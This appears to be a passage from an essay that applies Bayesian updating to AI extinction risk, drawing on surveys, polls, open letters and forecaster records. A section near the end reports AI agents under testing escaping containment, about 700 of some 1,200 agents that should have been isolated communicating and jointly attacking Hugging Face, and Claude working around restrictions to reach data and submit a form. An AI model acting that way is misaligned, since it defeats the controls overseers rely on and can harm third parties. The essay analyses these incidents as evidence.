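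Her best argument concerns respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". They also gave a median of 5%, and people who have hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have answered the survey to warn others about them.

This rules out the simplest kind of bias, in which activists pushed up the median, but other kinds are still possible. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. They may have given the question less thought than their senior colleagues would have. Two of the twelve people who explained why they refused the 2024 survey said they wanted to prevent some of its consequences, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people are too few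 to estimate how common that motive is.

### Two readings of the steady 5%

Researchers first gave a median estimate of 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown. The median was the same in 2023, after a year of intense publicity, and it didn't change when AI Impacts added four more publication venues. These dates suggest that researchers reached the figure before AI risk became a popular cause and kept to it while others campaigned for and against the idea, which would make it close to an independent judgment. This should reassure readers who fear that the whole field got its worry from a few campaigners, though it doesn't make AI itself less worrying.

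On the other reading, 5% is what people write when they mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". The best evidence for this is the finding that Grace uses against the activist story. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not depend on thinking about it. If researchers would write 5% whether or not the danger was serious, their answers add no evidence about it, however many of them respond.

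Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. We would expect this if they were answering 5% out of habit. It is also consistent with careful judgment, because two of the three direct questions have no deadline, and a danger can arrive 13 years sooner without becoming more likely in the end.

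An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, gives the default-answer reading some support. They told one group of people how unlikely some rare events are, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), before asking them to estimate the risk of extinction as "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Perhaps many people who write 5% have never compared that figure with the risks they know.

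Grace doubts that this explains her results. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to use a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant what they wrote while their colleagues at 5% meant practically zero. Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. If thinking about the subject led people to conclude that 5% was absurdly high, we would expect these researchers to give lower figures.

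That last argument is fairly convincing against reading 5% as one in a million, but less convincing as a defence of 5%. The researchers who had thought most about the danger are also the most likely to have read the campaigners' books or to have chosen the subject because it worried them. Those who had thought least about it are free of that influence, but they haven't examined the arguments. The survey doesn't contain a large group of people who clearly examined the arguments and clearly formed their views independently.

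Opinion can also change without moving the median. Suppose a quarter of researchers write 5% as a default, 45% write a lower figure and 30% a higher one. The median is 5%. If some years later 30% write a lower figure and 45% a higher one, the median is still 5%, even though 15% of the field has moved from below 5% to above it. Judging whether researchers are becoming more worried therefore requires looking at the whole distribution, especially at how many give high figures.

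In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, the cutoff for H, depending on how the question was worded. Researchers were thus divided on H, with somewhat more against it than for it on most versions of the question. On the first direct question, the mean answer was 16.2%, above the cutoff because some researchers gave very high figures, while the median was below it. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore both truthfully cite answers to the same question in support of their views on H.

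Grace points out that people used to assume that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for everyone else to worry less. On either reading, that assumption was wrong in 2023, and it had probably been wrong for years. A reader who relied on it should become more worried on learning this, but by no more than the experts' supposed calm had reassured them.

### The public

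Most Americans already thought AI might destroy humanity a year before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% said this was "somewhat" or "very" likely, and 63% thought AI would probably advance beyond human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In mid-September 2026, with the resignation still in the news, about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

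The second poll could have produced a higher number than the first (67% compared with 53%) even if nobody had changed their mind after Coxon's thread, because its phrase "moderate risk" is a weaker claim than the first poll's "somewhat likely". Many people would call a 10% chance of dying in surgery a moderate risk, but very few would say they were likely to die.

People who choose "somewhat likely" may not have a probability in mind. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for one, they gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. Experts gave 62%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 70%. The public gave this much smaller disaster a lower probability than either of the other groups did, yet most Americans in the YouGov poll thought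 it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The samples were different, and some people may expect the destruction to come after 2050, but a more likely explanation is that many YouGov respondents were expressing unease about AI.

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not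 stop it.

People across party lines are concerned about the speed of AI, but YouGov found fear of extinction growing only among liberals. Conservatives who want AI to slow down may be thinking mainly about jobs, data centres or their children. A reader who treats demand for regulation as a measure of belief in extinction would count them all as believers.

A poll's sponsor can also affect what it measures. In autumn 2025, three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for such regulation. Its result agrees with polls by news organisations, so there is no particular reason to doubt it, but a campaign group has less reason to publish an unfavourable poll.

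### The open letters

The extinction statement that AI scientists and industry figures signed in 2023 specified the outcome but not its probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it honestly, since a 1% chance of human extinction would justify a great deal of effort. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories didn't think the risk was negligible, but much weaker evidence for H.

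*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies in July, says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories did not mention extinction, and they asked only for the tools that a slowdown would need. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

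Vague wording makes it easier to collect signatures, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes. This letter could be signed by an employee who expects a catastrophe or by one who thinks AI will probably be wonderful but wants governments to be able to slow it down. The names are more informative than the number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. Both know what their companies' unreleased models can do, and neither had an obvious career reason to say that the companies might lose control of them.

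John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. If others signed for the same reason, the statement may mostly have revealed concerns that insiders already had.

### Whose forecasts have earned weight

One way to choose between groups that disagree is to compare their past forecasts. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies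 passed that figure by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models had already solved 94% by September.

This record should affect a reader's estimate of the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute's figures make it possible to see roughly how. If r is the probability of rapid progress, and we ignore everything between the two scenarios, then:

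P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

A reader who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk at 3.6%. If Todd's results persuaded them to trust the people who expected fast progress, and they raised that chance to 60%, their estimate of the risk would nearly double, to 6.8%, even though they had learned nothing new about how dangerous such AI would be.

But this reasoning can't raise the reader's estimate above 10%, however good the forecasters' record becomes. To go higher, the reader would need a reason to think that the experts have underestimated the danger of rapid progress itself, and accurate predictions about revenue or mathematics don't provide one. A forecaster can predict a test score by extending a trend, then check the result a year later. A catastrophe also depends on how future AI systems and governments behave, and nobody has a record of predicting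 that.

Todd's scores are also weaker evidence of skill than the number of questions suggests, because the 18 months are closer to one test than to dozens. If AI in general advances faster than expected, revenue, mathematics and most other measures will all beat the forecasts. Everyone who expected faster progress will then score well on all of those questions, including people who always expect it.

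The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI progress weaken one argument for calm. People who assume that the future will resemble the past usually forecast well, and that assumption would lead them to low estimates of extinction risk, but it led the superforecasters astray on AI progress. If they gave low estimates of extinction risk only because they expected slow progress, they should now raise them. The last 18 months give them much less reason to do so if their estimates came from a belief that societies usually get new dangers under control.

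Skilled forecasters also disagree about the danger. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even excluding those who answered zero, their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

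Forecasters have begun to predict smaller events that we can check, which may make it easier to tell whose judgment of AI's dangers is good. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance of one by 2031. The experts also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028.

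On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order narrowly failed to count, because the models had already been released. The experts underestimated how fast the technology would advance. If they also underestimated how soon governments would act, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe might need to go down.

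## A worked update for AI risk

Someone who first heard about AI extinction risk in September 2026 saw expert estimates, resignations, opinion polls and politicians' reactions in the same week. Much of this came from the same few sources, and some was years old, so the result depends heavily on the order in which the person sorts and counts it.

### The procedure

1. Write down a prior for H, the serious-risk hypothesis, as it stood before you learned what other people think.
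2. List what you have observed, including who said it, when, and what it cost them.
3. Cross out whatever you already knew, and reduce the weight of whatever you expected.
4. Group the remaining opinions by source, so that people who rely on the same arguments are in the same group.
5. Give each group a single likelihood ratio by asking how probable its opinion was if H is true and how probable if H is false.
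6. Multiply the ratios of groups whose mistakes are roughly independent. If two groups overlap, count the second only for what it adds to the first.
7. Change the inputs you are least sure of and see how far the answer moves.

### A newcomer

Suppose a newcomer gives H a credence of 10% after hearing roughly what AI companies are trying to build, but before hearing any expert's opinion of the danger. The newcomer then learns that many people who have studied the arguments think the danger is serious, that some insiders have said so at a cost or have changed their minds, and that the public is alarmed. Reasonable ratios for these are 2.3, 1.5 and 1.1:

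2.3 × 1.5 × 1.1 ≈ 3.8

The odds of H rise from 1:9 to 3.8:9, a probability of about 30%. If catastrophe has a 20% chance when H is true and 0.5% when it is false, the newcomer's overall chance of catastrophe rises from about 2.5% to 6.4%.

Suppose the newcomer starts from the same prior and the same news but skips step 4 and treats a margin of ten experts in favour of H as independent votes. If each expert is right 60% of the time, Condorcet's formula puts the probability of H at about 87% and the chance of catastrophe at about 17%.

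All three ratios are judgments, and another careful person could choose different ones.

### Why 2.3, 1.5 and 1.1

The 2.3 is the ceiling for a group whose members share the same arguments, if such arguments lead to the right reading of the evidence 70% of the time (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3). It seems fair to put that percentage well above 50%, because capable critics have attacked these arguments for years without refuting them, but near 100% would be too high, since nobody can test the final steps by experiment.

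A group reaches that ceiling only if it leans clearly one way, and experts on AI risk may not. AI researchers as a whole were divided on H in 2023, and skilled forecasters lean against it. Robins (2026) reports in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that the typical superforecaster this summer gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, up from earlier rounds of the same survey. Using 2.3 therefore means giving more weight to the people who know the arguments best, many of whom chose the field because they were worried. A newcomer who thinks informed opinion leans only slightly towards H could use 1.17, the ratio for a margin of one vote, and would end at 18% instead of 30%.

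Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's superforecasters and subject specialists on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The 1.5 is for people like Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity, and Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and later headed safety at the US government's centre for testing AI. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that recent progress led Christiano to see a meaningful risk. Chivers quotes him as fearing a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano announced this as he joined OpenAI's board, so he didn't lose a job over it, but he is among the people best placed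 to judge.

In the earlier example of a researcher who speaks up, a single costly statement had a ratio of 1.73. Most of that came from showing that the speaker was sincere, and sincerity is already built into the 2.3. The remaining evidence is that some of these people have seen systems the public hasn't, and that at least one moved because of what he saw. If such moves had a 60% chance of happening when H is true and a 40% chance when it is false, the ratio is 1.5. A stricter reader, who thinks these insiders mostly repeat the shared arguments, might use 1.2 and end at about 25%.

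Changes of mind in the other direction belong in the same group, though a newcomer is less likely to hear of them. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one person's move from a 5% chance of doom to 1%, partly because they doubted that the industry could afford the chips and energy it would need to keep growing on trend.

It also helps to ask why an estimate changed. Robins, a blogger, went from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, mostly by giving less weight to superforecasters and none to the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials. Robins' own reading of the arguments rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Applying the previous year's overall discount to the new reading would have given about 4%. The new weights may well be better than the old ones, but a reader who has already decided how far to trust superforecasters learns very little from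 Robins' decision to trust them less.

The 1.1 for public attention is low because the attention came from people hearing old estimates. Attention also rises and falls without much connection to the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written before the September episode, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead. AI systems did not become safer in between, so someone who treated attention as strong evidence would have become less worried while the systems grew more capable.

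A ratio of exactly 1 would be slightly too low, because the public is less likely to stay interested for long in a claim that experts could easily refute. But using 1 instead of 1.1 makes little difference to the newcomer's final estimate, which would be 28%.

### How reliable the shared arguments are

The newcomer's result depends mostly on the 70% figure for how often arguments of this kind lead experts to the right reading of the evidence. The table changes only that figure and keeps the other two ratios at 1.5 and 1.1. The last column is for the reader who starts at 10%.

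| Reliability of the shared arguments | Ratio for expert opinion | Combined ratio | H, starting at 1% | H, starting at 10% | H, starting at 50% | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2% | 18% | 67% | 4.0% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4% | 30% | 79% | 6.4% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14.9 | 13% | 62% | 94% | 12.6% |

Two newcomers who disagree only about this input can end up at 18% and 62%. They would gain more from discussing whether experts usually judge this kind of argument correctly than from looking for more experts.

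Someone who can't choose between the three rows should average the reliabilities, not the ratios. If 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 seem equally likely, the average reliability is about 0.72. The experts' opinion had a 72% chance of pointing towards H if H is true and a 28% chance if it is false, a ratio of about 2.5. The newcomer ends at 32%. Averaging the three ratios gives 4.2 and a credence of 43%, which is too high because the ratio of 9 for a reliability of 0.9 dominates the average.

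### An early believer and a sceptic

An early believer has followed the subject for years and gives H 60%. That figure already accounts for the expert surveys and the 2023 statement on extinction, so expert opinion gets a ratio of 1. The believer always expected the public to become alarmed eventually, with a probability of about 95% if H is true and 90% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 1.05. Only the insiders' moves were partly a surprise, so they get a ratio of 1.2. The combined ratio is 1.26, which raises the believer's probability from 60% to 65%.

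If the believer had used the newcomer's 3.8, they would have reached 85%. This believer should check steps 2 and 3 most closely, using any dated forecasts they made and any notes on which experts they had already counted.

A sceptic has spent months on the arguments and thinks they contain a flaw most experts share. The sceptic gives H a probability of 3%, is 80% sure the arguments are no better than a coin toss as a guide to H, and leaves a 20% chance that they are reliable 70% of the time. The average reliability is then 54%, which gives expert opinion a likelihood ratio of 54/46, or 1.17. The insiders get 1.2, because they probably accept the same flawed arguments, and public attention gets 1.1.

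| | Newcomer | Early believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in H before | 10% | 60% | 3% |
| Ratio for expert opinion | 2.3 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Ratio for costly changes of mind | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ratio for public attention | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| Combined ratio | 3.8 | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| Credence in H after | 30% | 65% | 4.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe before | 2.5% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe after | 6.4% | 13.2% | 1.4% |
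| Input to argue about | How reliable the shared arguments are | What they had already counted or expected | Whether experts could have seen the flaw |

The sceptic's case depends on the 80% figure. That figure is easier to defend if the flaw concerns economics or politics than if machine learning researchers could have recognised it. A sceptic who was only 50% sure would use a ratio of 1.5 for expert opinion and end just below 6%. The sceptic would learn more by showing the supposed flaw to people who disagree, as Lewis advises, than by reading another poll.

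Real disagreements can be wider than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried to resolve their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The sceptical group's figure is below our model's minimum of 0.5%. Suppose we lower the chance of catastrophe when H is false to 0.1%. A person at 0.12% must then give H about one chance in a thousand, and even the newcomer's ratio of 3.8 would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to about 0.18%.

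### Counting an incident once

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. During the test, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The immediate damage was limited, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, but it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

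The incident alarmed experts. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated it, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is one investigator's account. Cotra had assumed that a few AI agents had escaped separately. In fact, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had joined the attack. Cotra felt that, compared with the cheating by AI models publicly known six months earlier, this was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

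A reader who hears about both the attack and the experts' alarm may be tempted to count two pieces of evidence. Let I be the incident and R the experts' reaction. The correct ratio for the two together is:

[P(I | H) / P(I | not-H)] × [P(R | I and H) / P(R | I and not-H)]

The second factor measures how much the experts' reaction should change your belief in H once you know about the incident. Suppose an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if H is true and a 30% chance if H is false. Suppose also that, whether or not H is true, experts had an 80% chance of becoming more alarmed after such an incident and a 10% chance without one. The second factor is then 80% / 80%, or 1.

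| What a reader at 10% counts | Likelihood ratio | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | 2 | 18% |
| The experts' alarm, without knowing its cause | 1.7 | 16% |
| Both, correctly | 2 | 18% |
| Both, as if they were independent | 3.4 | 27% |

A reader who has never heard of the incident still gets some of the evidence it provides, indirectly, from the experts' alarm. If that reader later learns about the incident, their total update should rise from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2, an extra factor of only about 1.2.

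The second factor can be above 1 if the experts understand the incident better than the reader does. Cotra had studied the agents' messages, so someone who knew only the July headlines could learn a lot from Cotra's surprise. If experts had an 80% chance of becoming alarmed by the incident when H is true and 65% when it is false, the factor is 1.23 and the reader's probability for H ends at about 21%. After the investigators published their findings in August, anyone could read the details, so Cotra's reaction added less for those who did.

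The same incident can lie behind several items on a reader's list. Hajdari (2026), in *A gamble with our lives*, places Coxon's resignation after "a summer of AI containment failures". Coxon himself cited the recent hacks, and Christiano cited recent progress. The public then reacted to Coxon, and politicians reacted to the public. A newcomer who had already moved from 10% to 18% because of the Hugging Face attack should therefore use a ratio of about 1.2 for the insiders instead of 1.5. Combined with the other two ratios, that gives about 41%, compared with 46% if the newcomer counted the insiders in full.

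Evidence from further incidents also overlaps with evidence from the first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in the summer, and said they had minimal effects. Someone who had already concluded in July that AI agents will sometimes evade restrictions to finish a task would have expected more such reports, so the October report added little evidence.

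Readers may reasonably disagree about the incident's own ratio. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport treats the attack as a good example of the harms to expect soon, which are "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". If careless testing of capable hacking tools would have produced such an attack whether or not H is true, the ratio is close to 1. Robins concluded from the year's incidents that intelligent systems were less likely to become moral by themselves, but that people were more likely to catch a dangerous system in time, since the warnings had come gradually and officials had noticed them. Robins raised the chance of catching such a system from 20% to 30%.

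### From credence to action

How much a person should do about a danger doesn't rise in proportion to their credence. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of catastrophe by a fraction f, and that its cost is a fraction c of what the catastrophe would destroy. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the precaution is worth its cost when:

p × f > c

A precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth but sacrifices 0.4% of what is at stake is worthwhile when p is above 4%. The newcomer, who went from 2.5% to 6.4%, should now support it after opposing it before. The sceptic, who went from 1.1% to 1.4%, still opposes it. But a precaution that cuts the risk equally and sacrifices only 0.12% is worthwhile above 1.2%, so the sceptic should now support that one. A change of 0.3 percentage points can therefore reverse a decision, while the early believer's larger change reverses neither because the believer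 already supported both precautions.

When the stakes are very high, most precautions that require little sacrifice will already have been worthwhile before the news. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 2.5% risk of crashing either. If the newcomer was content at 2.5% but demands action at 6.4%, they had probably never thought about what 2.5% meant. For people who count future generations among the losses, precautions are worthwhile at even lower risks.

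How much priority to give AI risk depends on more than the size of the danger. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, who saw little evidence that human-level AI was close, preferred to choose between causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much an extra effort would achieve). The commenter's doubt about human-level AI looks weaker after this year's progress, but the three criteria are useful here because mainstreaming affects each of them differently. It may slightly raise a reader's estimate of the importance of AI risk, it makes the problem less neglected, and it can make some new policies possible.

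Suppose a campaign for a particular safety law had a 2% chance of success before September and has a 10% chance now. The early believer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has risen by less than a tenth, but the expected benefit of the campaign, by that estimate, has risen more than fivefold. For the newcomer, the expected benefit has risen about thirteenfold, because the campaign is five times as likely to succeed and the evidence has raised the newcomer's estimate of the risk by a factor of 2.6. Each extra campaigner may matter less now that there are so many, which would offset some of the increase.

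The 2% and 10% are invented, but governments were already starting to act. Answering before September, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 75% by 2034. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. Neither reaction is much evidence about H, but both matter to anyone deciding which policies to work on.

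Such an opening may not last. Amodei blames the backlash after 2023–2024 partly on people who used language reminiscent of religion and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. That is a reason to ask for measures that would still look sensible after public attention moves on.

Suppose governments do act, and better laws reduce the chance of catastrophe when H is true from 20% to 15%. The newcomer's estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe is then 4.9% instead of 6.4%. The early believer's is 9.9%, lower than the 12.2% they started with, even though they are now more confident that the danger is serious.
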